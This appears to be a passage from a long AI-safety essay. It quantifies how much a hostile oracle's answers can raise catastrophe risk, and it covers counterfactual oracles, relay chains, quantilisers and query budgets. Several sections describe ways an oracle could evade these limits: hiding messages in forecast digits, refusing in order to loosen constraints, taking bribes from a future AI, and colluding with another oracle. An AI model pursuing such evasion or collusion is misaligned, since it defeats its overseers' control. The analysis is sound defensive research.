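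One bit of max-information can at most double the probability of a one-in-a-million event. The usual measure of shared information, which is an average, gives no such protection. One bit on that measure can raise the same event's probability to about 2.5%.

Machine-learning competitions show how someone can deliberately exploit repeated answers. On sites such as Kaggle, competitors submit predictions for examples whose correct labels are secret, and a public leaderboard shows how well they scored on some of those examples. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on such a leaderboard. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. Each list kept matches slightly more than half of the secret labels used for the leaderboard, and the vote combines these small advantages.

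Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The final submission scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels, because the attacker had learned about the secret labels behind the public score and nothing about the underlying problem. The leaderboard's error grew roughly with the square root of the number of submissions.

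Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. They proved that this works by applying the union bound to a tree of every transcript the leaderboard could produce. Because a score can improve by a clear margin only a limited number of times, most answers are repeats and the tree stays small. The error then grows much more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

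A similar count applies to yes-or-no answers if yes is rare. A thousand answers normally allow 2^1,000 transcripts. If the series ends at the tenth yes, they allow only about 2^78, because the positions of the yeses determine the whole transcript. But 2^78 is still about 3 × 10^23, and multiplying any realistic risk of catastrophe by that factor gives a useless bound. In the calculation above, by contrast, a statistician can offset 78 bits with 30,000 more examples.

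When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed, because ordinary competitors had done little to exploit the public scores. Careless reuse may therefore do much less damage than the worst case allows. This result offers little reassurance about a hostile oracle, which would behave more like the attacker.

Competitors can also open several accounts, much as operators can run several copies of an oracle. The simplest form of the Ladder keeps a separate record for each team and assumes that nobody does this. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if a competitor has M accounts, the organisers need about M times as much data to keep the same accuracy. The attacker can combine what all the accounts reveal, even though each may reveal very little.

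## A worked case: a one-percent chance of unfriendly AI per window

The rules for adding and multiplying risks are easier to judge with a number. In the discussion that followed Armstrong's 2019 contest, a commenter supposed that people always look one month ahead and that an unfriendly AI has a 1% chance of arising and taking over in any given month. The commenter applied this figure only to an arrangement in which an oracle reports what people would write a month later, but it works just as well for simpler ones.

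The baseline risk, b, is the chance of unfriendly AI in a month when a fair coin gives the answers. This example sets b at 1%, which is a round number and not a forecast. The risk stays at 1% each month whatever happened in earlier months, so it comes to about 11.4% a year.

### Answers that affect one month or many

If the answers don't affect the danger, the world has a 99% chance of getting through each month without a takeover. The chance of a takeover at some point is then 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, over ten months and 63% over a hundred.

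If a hostile oracle gives every answer, and each answer affects only the month in which people receive it, the risk of a takeover is at most 2% a month, or 18% over ten months and 87% over a hundred. The cumulative risk passes 50% in the 69th month without any influence from the oracle, but could do so as early as the 35th with the worst possible answers.

The limits rise much faster if all the answers bear on one outcome. Suppose a laboratory asks one question a month about the design of a new machine and switches the machine on in the sixth month. Six answers select one of 64 designs. In 64% of possible worlds, exactly one of those designs is an unfriendly AI, and in the rest none is. If coin tosses chose the answers, they would select the fatal design, when there is one, with probability 1/64, so the risk would be 1%. An oracle that knows the fatal design can select it whenever there is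 one, so the risk is 64%.

A seventh answer removes the guarantee. With 128 designs, there could be a fatal one in every state of the world, and someone choosing by coin toss would still pick it less than 1% of the time.

| Months and answers | No influence | Each answer affects only its own month | All answers affect the last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 32% |
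| 6 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 64% |
| 7 | 6.8% | 13.2% | no limit |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | no limit |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | no limit |

The last column gives the risk in the final month alone, while the two before it cover the whole period. If each month's risk depends on all the answers so far, the monthly limits of 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% add up to 62% after five months. The sixth month takes the total past 100%, so it no longer guarantees any safety.

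Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which operators could exceed this limit by accident. The operators trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. With a baseline of 1%, either half alone could raise the risk to at most 32%, but together they carry ten bits, more than enough to make a takeover certain. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the split safe only if the operators can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle.

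### A message from the end of the month

The commenter's own setup uses a counterfactual oracle. People ask it whether some line of research will pay off within a month. If the oracle's answer is erased, they record a yes or a no at the end of the month, and the oracle's score depends on how well it predicted that record.

An unfriendly AI that takes over during the month can write the record, just as it could write the message that people promised to write to their past selves. An accurate oracle may pass that record on.

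Suppose the oracle works out how likely each record is and then draws one at random in those proportions. In 99% of draws people wrote the record, and the risk for the present month stays at 1%. In the other 1% the AI wrote it, and its one bit can raise the risk to at most 2%. The total is at most

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 2% = 1.01%.

If people ask for a page of text instead, an AI that writes the page might make its own early arrival certain. The limit is then 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or 1.99%. Reading more pages raises the risk, and someone who samples a hundred has a 63% chance of reading at least one that an unfriendly AI wrote.

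The 1.01% figure depends on the assumption that honest records are no more dangerous than answers chosen by coin flip, which isn't true for every question. It also depends on the present month being no more dangerous than usual when the predicted month contains a takeover. This second assumption is doubtful because both months start from the same facts. If a secret project is close to building an unfriendly AI, it threatens both months, so hostile messages arrive when the world is already in the most danger.

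This overlap can raise the limit to at most 1.5%. Hostile messages arrive in 1% of cases. Let c be the part of the coin's 1% risk that falls in those cases. One bit can at most double that part, so it adds at most c. It also adds at most 1% − c, because only that share of cases is hostile and doesn't already end in catastrophe under the coin. The smaller of these two limits is never more than 0.5%.

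A third assumption is that hostile messages are as rare as takeovers, but they can be much more common if people ask for something impressive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use AI systems that only predict, explains this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a machine. Similarly, if a predictor has to show a complete solution to a very hard problem, dated next year, it may predict that the most likely source is a deceptive AI.

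Suppose people have a 0.1% chance of solving such a problem within the month, and an unfriendly AI that took over would publish a convincing "solution" half the time. The probability of a solution by people is then 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.1%, and the probability of one by the AI is 0.5%. If a solution appears, the chance that an AI wrote it is about 83%. Anyone who reads the whole text runs a risk of about 84%. Someone who takes only a yes or no from the same source runs a risk of at most 1.83%, because even a reply that is certain to be hostile can only double the 1% baseline.

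An unfriendly AI would need little effort to exploit this, since it would only have to publish work that would manipulate people if a predictor showed it to them before publication. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that even a rough guess at such a text by a predictor far less intelligent than the AI might be dangerous.

Asking what people could write today, instead of next year, is meant to exclude future AIs, but a sudden solution today is so improbable that the predictor may again attribute it to a hidden AI. The study's preferred approach is to predict people doing the work in a world without advanced AI, if a predictor can be made to model such a world reliably.

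### Samples, most likely answers and averages

The commenter's example didn't in fact ask the oracle for a random draw. It asked whether the chance of a yes was above 20%. Let y be the chance that honest people would record a yes, and u the chance that an unfriendly AI would. The oracle's probability for a yes is then

0.99y + 0.01u.

The AI can set u anywhere between 0 and 1, which moves the total by at most one percentage point. This can change the oracle's reply only if y lies between about 19.2% and 20.2%. Within that range, the AI always decides the reply, even though it arises in only one future out of a hundred.

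The commenter described this as giving the AI a 1% chance of one bit. That is about right as an average, because the band is about one percentage point wide and most questions fall outside it. For a question inside the band, the limit is 2%, and people who don't know y can't tell whether their question is inside it.

The same is true when the oracle gives the most likely answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a reward under which the oracle does best by giving the most probable answer and its true probability. On a yes-or-no question, a future AI can change the oracle's choice if honest people would say yes between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The most likely answer is therefore safer than a sampled one when the question has a clear favourite.

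For long texts, however, a 1% chance of an unfriendly AI can determine which answer is most likely. Honest people might write any of a million pages with equal probability, about one in a million each. An unfriendly AI that always writes the same page gives that page a probability of 1%, about 10,000 times that of any other. An oracle that names the most likely page will name the AI's page every time, whereas a random draw would pick it once in a hundred. Even a list of 200 research projects is too long if people would choose each equally often, because each has a probability of about 0.5% and the AI can add 1% to any one.

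The basic counterfactual design asks for an average, which is vulnerable in a third way. If a recorded share price must lie between 0 and 200 dollars, an AI that controls 1% of futures can move the average by up to two dollars. If the oracle reports the price to the cent, the AI can choose among about 200 reports, which is more than seven bits. Rounding the forecast to the nearest ten dollars would remove the AI's influence in most cases and leave it one bit in the rest.

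### Relaying messages through many months

A year's notice would be more useful than a month's, and people could get it if those in January read a message from February, whose writers had read one from March, and so on. The forum writer cousin_it, who proposed the original scheme of predicting one's own later message, warned against this kind of relay in the same comment. If continued use of the chain would eventually lead to an unfriendly AI, that AI could send a message back along it and make its own arrival earlier and more likely. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong awarded cousin_it $150 for finding this flaw, which he called the "bucket chain". His main prize for the counterfactual oracle, $350, went to Wei Dai for suggestions in which the oracle reports what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Such questions are useful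 because their answers come from a predicted future, which also exposes them to this flaw.

The size of the danger depends on how much each message can carry. Start at the far end of a chain that stops in December. Nobody sends December a message, so the risk of a takeover in December is 1%. People in November read a yes or a no from December, which is hostile with a probability of 1%, so their risk is at most 1.01%. October's message is hostile with a probability of 1.01%. In general, if the risk in one month is p, the limit for the month before it is

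p′ = (1 − p) × b + p × 2b = b(1 + p).

The limits run 1%, 1.01%, 1.0101% and so on, converging to b / (1 − b), or about 1.0101%, where p′ equals p. However long the chain, future windows add only about a hundredth of the original risk.

With messages of unlimited length, a hostile one makes a takeover in the earlier month certain, and the rule becomes

p′ = (1 − p) × b + p.

Each month in the chain then multiplies the chance of getting through safely by 0.99, so the risk for the first month of an n-month chain is 1 − 0.99^n. This is 9.6% for ten months and 63% for a hundred.

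These are the same percentages as in the case without any influence, but they now describe the chance of a takeover in the first month, because the chain has brought forward the whole danger of the next hundred months. The chain can't create danger from nothing, since it needs some AI to arise in the future and write the first hostile message.

For a message from the end of February to reach January, an erasure must hide January's answer while both months pass. The rule for one-bit messages leaves out the possibility that an AI could also take over during January in that version of events. Counting this possibility raises the settled risk to about 1.02%.

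A more important assumption is that people write a fresh message each month from their own experience. If they instead pass on the yes or no they received, one hostile author anywhere in the chain is enough to corrupt it. After a hundred months, the bit is more likely than not to be hostile. The doubling limit still holds for each month separately, so each month's risk rises towards 2% but not beyond it.

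### The critical answer length

Messages of a few bits fall between these two cases. A hostile message of k bits can raise a month's risk to at most 2^k × b, as long as that product is below 100%. The rule for fresh messages becomes

p′ = (1 − p) × b + p × 2^k × b = b[1 + (2^k − 1)p].

Applying the rule again and again adds ever smaller terms, each (2^k − 1)b times the one before. The sum settles at

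p = b / (1 − (2^k − 1)b).

With b at 1%, the formula works for up to six bits.

| Bits per message | Possible messages | Most that one hostile message can do | Risk per month in a very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 1.01% |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 1.03% |
| 3 | 8 | 8% | 1.08% |
| 4 | 16 | 16% | 1.18% |
| 5 | 32 | 32% | 1.45% |
| 6 | 64 | 64% | 2.70% |
| 7 | 128 | 100% | approaches 100% |

The critical length is the number of bits, k, at which 2^k × b reaches 100%. It equals log₂(1/b), or about 6.6 bits for a baseline b of 1%. A hostile message of seven bits can therefore guarantee an earlier takeover, and a longer message does not increase this risk.

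The number of permitted answers needn't be a power of two, and near the critical length a few extra answers raise the risk sharply. The settled risk is 2.7% with 64 answers, 9.1% with 90, 50% with 99, and 100% with 100. The risk approaches these levels as the chain gets longer. With 99 possible answers, the risk for the first month is at most 9.1% in a ten-month chain and 43% in a hundred-month one.

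The settled figures are monthly risks, so they add up for people who keep using the chain. Over a hundred months, the total risk is 63.4% without any messages, 63.8% with one-bit messages, and as much as 93.5% with six-bit messages. The six-bit limit therefore marks where the guarantee disappears, and a cautious operator would stay well below it.

These results all depend on the baseline b, which nobody knows. If b were 4% instead of 1%, the critical length would be about 4.6 bits, and a chain of five-bit messages that seemed to carry a risk of 1.45% could end in near-certain disaster. The risk from a chain of one-bit messages would settle at about 4.2%, so short answers leave much more room for a mistake about b.

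### What the future AI and the oracle would have to want

The hostile messages would have to come from an AI with a rather unusual motive. The AI arises in a world where an erasure hid the oracle's answer, so its message can make a difference only in the version of events where people read the answer. Wei Dai pointed out that the AI must therefore be willing to give something up in its own world for the sake of another. He compared this with the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which someone who has lost a coin toss must decide whether to pay, knowing that a reliable predictor would have rewarded a willing payer if the toss had gone the other way.

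If only some unfriendly AIs have this motive, the long chain becomes much less dangerous. Suppose half of them do, and the others write messages that don't affect the risk. The risk for the first month then settles at just under 2%, even with unlimited messages. If nine in ten have the motive, it settles at 9.2%. It reaches 100% only if every unfriendly AI takes part, because a single uninterested author breaks the chain. This offers little reassurance about a single step, though, because writing a page would take a powerful AI almost no effort.

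Armstrong described a version of the chain in which an AI that takes over within the oracle's prediction range can bribe the oracle to distort its forecast. The AI rewards the oracle either by making the forecast come true or by breaking into the box and giving it the maximum reward. In exchange, the forecast must contain a message that leads people to launch an unfriendly AI sooner. The oracle needs only ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning to accept, because the AI really would reward it in the erased month.

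Such a bribe can make every answer hostile, not just one in a hundred. In a long forecast, the oracle could hide the message in the last digits, which barely reduces accuracy, so even a 1% chance of a larger reward outweighs the loss. A yes-or-no answer has no spare digits to hide a message in. If the AI can't offer more than the normal reward for a correct answer, the bribe works only when honest yeses and noes are almost equally likely, within the same 49.5% to 50.5% band as before. If it can offer much more, it may make every answer hostile, and the limit for the month goes back to 2%.

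### Breaking the chain

Participants in the discussion found a rule that stops the relay. Whenever an erasure hides an oracle's answer, people must stop using all oracles until the end of the period that oracle was predicting. The predicted future then contains no messages from later months, so nothing can travel back more than one step. With unlimited messages and a chain of a hundred months, the rule cuts the limit for the first month from 63% to 1.99%. Since erasures are rare, an insurance fund could compensate clients for the interruption.

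Armstrong and O'Rourke had already advised against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle would expect people to do this, so it would predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer instead of one in which they had read neither.

Both rules work only if people follow them during the erased month, when they have just lost access to a useful machine's answers and could ask other machines instead. Armstrong also suggested rewarding each oracle only when its own answer and those of all other oracles within its range are erased together. That requires a complete list of the other oracles, including any that rivals run in secret. The scheme also slows learning, because a counterfactual oracle gets feedback only from erasures. If three oracles' answers each have an independent 1% chance of erasure, all three are erased together only one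 time in a million, so the oracles' owners would need to use a single random draw for all of them.

A gap in coverage is simpler. If no oracle's prediction range includes a given date, no message from after that date can reach the people before it. A gap every ten months would keep the first-month risk at or below 9.6%, even with unlimited messages. But the people who leave a gap protect their predecessors, and depend on their successors to do the same for them.

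Shorter prediction ranges also help by giving an AI less time to arise and take over before the oracle's range ends. If a 1% monthly risk is spread evenly over ten-minute windows, each window has a baseline risk of about 2.3 in a million. The critical length then rises from 6.6 bits to 18.7, in line with Armstrong's view that oracles with shorter ranges can give longer answers. The calculation covers only takeovers within those ten minutes, so it is of little use for judging advice that people keep following for months.

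Two oracles with separate erasures could also help each other directly. Each could answer with the design of an AI that would give the other its maximum reward. An oracle whose own answer was erased would then get that reward if people read the other's answer and built the AI. Erasing both answers together removes this incentive, because nobody reads either design in the months that count for the reward. A gap in coverage doesn't remove the incentive if both oracles work on the same side of the gap. The oracles could make this bargain without a future unfriendly AI to start it, so they could create the danger even if b were zero. Two free-text answers would be enough, but yes-or-no oracles would need many answers and people willing to assemble them.

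## Answers that carry less than one bit of optimisation

A one-word answer limits an oracle by leaving it few messages to choose from. Randomness can similarly limit an answer of any length, and can lower the limit below a factor of two (one bit).

### The c-fold rule

Before asking a question, the operators settle on a baseline that gives each possible answer some probability. They then choose an arrangement under which no answer is ever more than c times as likely as it is under the baseline. In any given state of the world, some answers lead to the catastrophe and the rest don't. Each fatal answer is at most c times as likely as before, so the chance of getting any of them is too. Averaging over all states gives

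risk ≤ c × r,

where r is the baseline risk. The oracle therefore applies at most log₂ c bits of optimisation. A free choice between yes and no gives c = 2, a free choice from a list of N gives c = N, and c = 1 leaves the oracle no influence at all.

The condition must hold in every state of the world, not just on average. An oracle that says yes exactly half the time over a year, like a fair coin, may still have picked the more dangerous answer every time, in which case c is 2.

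### A noisy yes or no

The simplest way to get c below 2 is to put a device outside the box that reverses the oracle's answer a quarter of the time. The oracle's chosen answer then comes out 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip, so c is 1.5. That is 0.58 bits of optimisation, and a baseline risk of 1% can rise to at most 1.5%.

The noise affects an honest oracle just as much, because its correct answers also get through only 75% of the time. If the device reverses a fraction f of the answers, c is 2(1 − f) and honest accuracy is 1 − f, which is always half of c. Operators who want 95% accuracy must accept a c of 1.9, or 0.93 bits, so they gain very little safety over a plain yes or no.

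Shannon's average, which gives only 0.19 bits for the noisy answer, would again understate the danger.

Noise keeps c below 2 only if the oracle cannot predict the noise. The doubling limit does not need this assumption, because the proof for one answer holds even if the oracle foresees every coin toss. But an oracle that knows when the device will reverse its answer can give the opposite of the answer it wants, and c goes back to 2. The operators should therefore lock in the oracle's answer before drawing the noise, preferably from a physical process rather than a program whose output the oracle might predict. They must also never see the original answer, even in a log file.

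People who dislike 75% accuracy will be tempted to ask again and take a majority vote, but the vote restores the oracle's influence at the same rate as it restores accuracy.

| Noisy replies to one question | Accuracy of the majority | c if people act only on the majority | c if people may react to each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 84.4% | 1.69 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 89.6% | 1.79 | 7.6 |
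| 11 | 96.6% | 1.93 | 86.5 |

The noise affects honest and hostile answers alike, so any procedure that filters it out helps both equally. If a program reports only the majority answer, c can never exceed 2, because there are only two possible reports. If people see all the replies, the pattern of yeses and noes is also a message, and the factor of 1.5 applies once for each reply.

### Differential privacy and a hundred messages

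Gurkenglas, a pseudonymous entrant in Armstrong's 2019 contest, proposed a more selective use of noise. A counterfactual oracle estimates how likely people would be to write each possible message if the oracle's answer were erased, and a program samples 100 messages using those probabilities. In Gurkenglas's example, unfriendly AIs wrote ten of the messages, so a person who read one at random would have a 10% chance of reading a hostile one. Gurkenglas wanted people to read none of them and instead ask a simple program questions about the whole list.

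The program would use differential privacy, a technique for answering questions about, say, a medical database without exposing any single patient. It randomises each answer so that changing one record changes the probability of every possible answer by only a small factor. Here the records are messages and the factor is 1%. In the worst case the ten hostile authors work together and choose their messages to suit the question. Even so, they can make any answer at most

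1.01^10 = 1.105

times as likely as it would have been with ten honest messages in their place. That is about 0.14 bits. The factors multiply from one question to the next, so seven questions allow 1.01^70, or just over 2, which is about one bit.

Gurkenglas's sample question was how many of the messages a crude text-processing program would classify as panicked. Changing one message changes the true count by at most one, so the program can add a random error whose probability falls by a factor of 1.01 for each unit increase in its size.

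That error averages about 100, and the true count can only lie between 0 and 100, so the reply is nearly worthless. If people use a whole bit on this one question, the average error falls to about 14. Drawing more messages doesn't help, because the number of hostile ones grows in proportion. A smaller hostile share does help. With one hostile message in a hundred, a one-bit question has an average error of only 1.3. But nobody knows the hostile share, and if 20 messages were hostile instead of 10, the original 1% rule would give a c of 1.22 instead of 1.105.

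Wei Dai objected that the constraint seemed to rule out many of the most desirable uses of a counterfactual oracle, including all of his own entries in the contest, and that counting panicked messages did not seem very useful. The arithmetic supports him. Changing all 100 messages, one at a time, can make an answer at most 1.01^100, or 2.7, times as likely. A list of 100 brilliant research papers can therefore produce any particular page of text at most 2.7 times as often as 100 pages of gibberish. Gibberish would almost never produce a useful design, so the brilliant papers would almost never produce one either.

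Gurkenglas agreed that the method would completely scramble a list that someone just wanted to read. It suits questions with a few possible answers, where a nearly right answer is almost as useful as the right one. The suggested example was to ask for future share prices and calculate a trading policy that makes money even if some forecasts are fake. Gurkenglas saw a drawback in this too, because the trader willing to assume the fewest hostile forecasts would make the most money.

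### Quantilisers

Adding noise to a finished answer spoils good and bad answers alike. A quantiliser uses randomness earlier, when it selects the answer, which keeps some of the benefit of choosing well. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as everything a person might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the stated goal and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

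A quantiliser that chooses from the top fraction q of ordinary actions makes each of them 1/q times as likely as before and never takes the others, so c = 1/q. Choosing from the top 10% can multiply the expected harm by at most 10, which is 3.3 bits, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100, or 6.6 bits. To stay below one bit, the quantiliser must choose from more than half of the ordinary actions. With the top 80%, c is 1.25 and the limit is 0.32 bits, but this only rules out the worst fifth.

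For a given c, no method does better at the stated goal than a quantiliser. Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* sets out Taylor's proof of this. If no action may be more than c times as likely as usual, the best plan is to give the top-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second, and so on until the total reaches 100%. A quantiliser assigns probability in this way.

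Suppose the operators collect 1,000 ordinary research plans, one of which would end in disaster, and a hostile oracle ranks them, putting the disastrous plan near the top. If the operators then draw one of the top 100 by lot, they get the disastrous plan 1% of the time, ten times the 0.1% risk of drawing from all 1,000. They don't need to trust the ranking, only the original collection and the lottery. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt and colleagues, 2017) uses randomness for a similar purpose. Its agent picks at random among states that appear to earn a high reward, because some of those rewards may be false. The paper compares this with the sorting method Quicksort, which is usually fast but very slow in the worst case.

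A quantiliser's weak point is the trusted distribution it draws from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where that distribution would come from and how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk. It also warns that repeatedly adjusting q may seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilisers.

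Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method on three simple games in which the stated score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In the pinball game, for instance, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Programs that maximised the score exploited such flaws in all three games, and the quantilisers did better by the designer's standard. But only one quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation of human players. It played a game about a hopping robot and chose from the top 1% of recorded play, which is a c of 100. In the other two games, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. These games therefore give no evidence that a quantiliser held below one bit would be worth building.

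Carey also found that the guarantee can fail if actions may have unlimited hidden benefits as well as unlimited hidden harms, because rare enormous benefits can make a harmful set of actions look acceptable on average. The c-fold rule for catastrophes avoids this problem because it concerns a probability, which can't be negative, so nothing can cancel out the harm.

Repetition causes the same problem here as it does with plain answers. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long series of decisions, but only by assuming that the costs are independent, an assumption similar to the condition under which an oracle's risks add instead of multiply.

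### Random draws in place of short messages

One forum writer argued that a quantiliser is nothing new. If 2^n plans are drawn at random and numbered, an optimiser limited to n bits of output can name the best one, which is about as good as a typical plan from the top 1/2^n. The writer concluded that a quantiliser does as well as an optimiser with a short output, give or take a constant number of bits, and called the idea a failure because MIRI was already dissatisfied with restricting an AI's output.

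The comparison is sound for performance, but the "constant" matters for safety, since ten extra bits would allow a thousandfold increase in risk. The optimiser is also limited only if the list is random. If the oracle can define the list, a short number can refer to anything.

A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* gives a practical way to apply the same idea, which is to sample N actions and take the best. By the union bound, any action is at most N times as likely to be chosen this way as it is to come up in a single draw, so c = N.

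Building a machine that quantilises by itself is harder. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the design more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build, and a researcher commenting on Forethought's newsletter said that how to train one is an open problem.

Ordinary training of language models similarly penalises moving too far from the original model, but the penalty limits an average, while the c-fold rule needs a limit on the largest ratio. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which a model rarely produces bad outputs and an automated judge wrongly prefers them. Suppose the model produces them one time in 1,000, the judge scores them one point too high, and training multiplies an output's relative probability by e^10 for each extra point. The trained model then produces bad outputs 95.7% of the time, which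 is 957 times as often as before, or nearly ten bits of optimisation.

The proposed remedy is to have experts check a sample of outputs that includes more of the rare ones that training might amplify, and to correct the judge before training begins. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery, this reduced the problem, while checking typical outputs did not. The guarantee assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which, according to the paper, usually can't be verified. The method corrects the judge but doesn't cap c, so it would do little against a model that was hostile for other reasons.

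### An oracle that proves its own limit

Another proposal, from Gurkenglas, applies the c-fold rule directly to long answers from an untrusted oracle. The operators fix a default distribution over all strings of text, for example one that favours short strings and gives strings of equal length the same probability. They keep only the acceptable answers, such as valid proofs of a theorem, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%. The oracle then submits a program that produces answers at random, along with a proof that no answer is more than c times as likely as under the rescaled default. If a simple, trusted checker confirms the proof, the operators run the program once.

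If there are 1,000 equally likely acceptable answers and c is 4, the oracle must spread its program over at least 250 of them. If one of the 1,000 is deadly, the operators receive it at most 0.4% of the time. A yes-or-no oracle is the special case with two acceptable answers and c = 2.

Setting c to 1 would be safest, but the oracle would have to show that it had found every acceptable answer, which is usually much harder than finding one. Each doubling of c makes the task easier and gives the oracle another bit of optimisation.

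The oracle can also send a signal by declining to submit anything. The fair comparison is now with a coin that decides whether an answer appears at all, so the option to refuse raises the limit from c to 2c. Even at c = 1, the oracle has one bit. The operators must make their random draw after the oracle has committed itself. If it could see each draw, refuse it and have them draw again, it could wait for the deadly answer, and c would no longer limit the risk.

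Gurkenglas called it disastrous to relax the limit and try again after a refusal if the oracle can cooperate with itself from one attempt to the next. Such an oracle would refuse in order to get more freedom from the operators. If they start at c = 1 and double it every time, 20 refusals bring c to just over a million. An answer with a one-in-a-million risk of harm when drawn from the default could then be certain to do harm. Giving up after the first refusal might also suit the oracle, if it expects some future AI with similar aims to benefit from people's failure to get an answer. Gurkenglas thought that outcome was hardly worse than never having run the oracle.

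The scheme also assumes that a random acceptable answer is safe, which may be false for some kinds of answer. Gurkenglas gave the example of programs that predict a sequence well. A random one might be dangerous, even if people working carefully might find a safe one. Mathematical proofs correspond closely to programs, so even a random proof of some theorems might be dangerous.

### Random restrictions on acceptable answers

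Fischer's method, described earlier, needs no proof from the oracle. To set the random condition, the operators pick a random hash function, which assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1. They accept only good answers that are assigned 0, so each good answer has a 1/m chance of qualifying.

If there are S good answers and D of them are dangerous, *How to safely use an optimizer* shows that about S/m good answers remain and that the chance that any dangerous one remains is at most D/m. The chance that nothing remains is below m/S. In the earlier example of a trillion good answers, 1,000 of them dangerous, the choice of m works out as follows.

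| m | Good answers left, on average | Chance that a dangerous one is left, at most | Chance that none is left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 100 billion | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 10% |

The c-fold rule applies here too. A random good answer is dangerous with probability D/S, and an oracle that can choose freely among the S/m surviving answers can multiply that probability by about S/m, to about D/m. If m is close to S, about one answer survives, and the oracle has almost no choice left beyond whether to withhold it. Fischer notes that the result approximates a quantiliser that draws at random from all the good answers. Quantilisers were meant to cope with a badly stated goal, whereas Fischer wanted protection from an optimiser that secretly pursues a different goal.

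Choosing m is difficult because nobody knows S or D. Fischer suggests estimating S from similar problems with known solutions. If m is too large, no good answer qualifies, and an honest oracle has no answer to give. A hostile oracle can imitate this by staying silent. One commenter proposed starting with a huge m and lowering it until an answer appears. Fischer replied that this is quite dangerous if the oracle is withholding answers, for the same reason that raising c is. If the operators start at a trillion and halve m after each refusal, 30 refusals bring it down to about 931. That is less than the number of dangerous answers, so the limit D/m is above 100%.

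Fischer hoped that people could catch such an oracle by comparing it with others, or scrap it and train a new one. But capable oracles might coordinate, as Christiano's genies could, and all refuse the same questions. Fischer regarded the method as a last resort and would have much preferred that nobody build such an oracle.

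## Setting a query budget

Anyone who runs an oracle despite these dangers has to set a query budget beforehand, which is a limit on how many answers, or bits of answer, people may take from it. The calculation is short, but it requires an estimate of the baseline risk, which is very hard to get.

### From an accepted risk to a number of questions

The operators first choose R, the risk of catastrophe they will accept from the whole series of questions. They then estimate b, the chance of catastrophe in one window if a fair coin answers that window's question. Suppose R is 0.1% and b is one in a million.

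The next decision is whether the risks add or multiply. They add if each answer's consequences stay separate from those of the others. A hostile oracle can then at most double the risk in each window, so the budget is the largest n for which

2nb ≤ R.

With these numbers, the operators may ask 500 questions.

If the answers may combine, the coin's risk over the whole series is at most nb, and a hostile oracle can multiply it by 2^n. The condition becomes

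2^n × n × b ≤ R.

Seven questions carry a risk of 128 × 7, or 896, in a million, which is just under the accepted 0.1%. Eight carry a risk of 2,048 in a million, about twice the accepted level, so the budget is seven questions.

Adding up a separate limit for each window, as in the one-percent example, allows eight windows. The limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on in a million add up to 510 in a million after eight windows and 1,022 in a million after nine. This method works only if the coin's risk is at most one in a million in every window, whereas the simpler formula holds however the coin's total risk is spread over the series.

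With R still at 0.1%, the simple formulas give these budgets.

| Baseline risk per window | Questions if risks add | Questions if risks multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 500 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5,000 | 9 |
| 1 in a billion | 500,000 | 15 |

Making every question ten times safer allows ten times as many questions if the risks add up, but only two or three extra questions if they multiply.

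Most real projects would fall in between. Suppose each decision depends on m answers, and different decisions have unrelated consequences. The risk then multiplies within a decision and adds between decisions, so each decision uses 2^m × m × b of the accepted risk.

| Answers per decision | Decisions allowed | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 125 | 250 |
| 3 | 41 | 123 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
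| 7 | 1 | 7 |

Operators who can't tell whether two answers will ever influence the same decision should assume they will. If they are wrong, they give up some questions they could safely have asked. The opposite mistake could let a hostile oracle combine hundreds of answers.

Two corrections may matter more than the choice of formula. The first applies if the machine could also cause the catastrophe by a route other than its answers, with probability h per window. Each separate question then uses up 2b + h of the allowed risk. With h at one in 100,000, the budget falls from 500 questions to 83.

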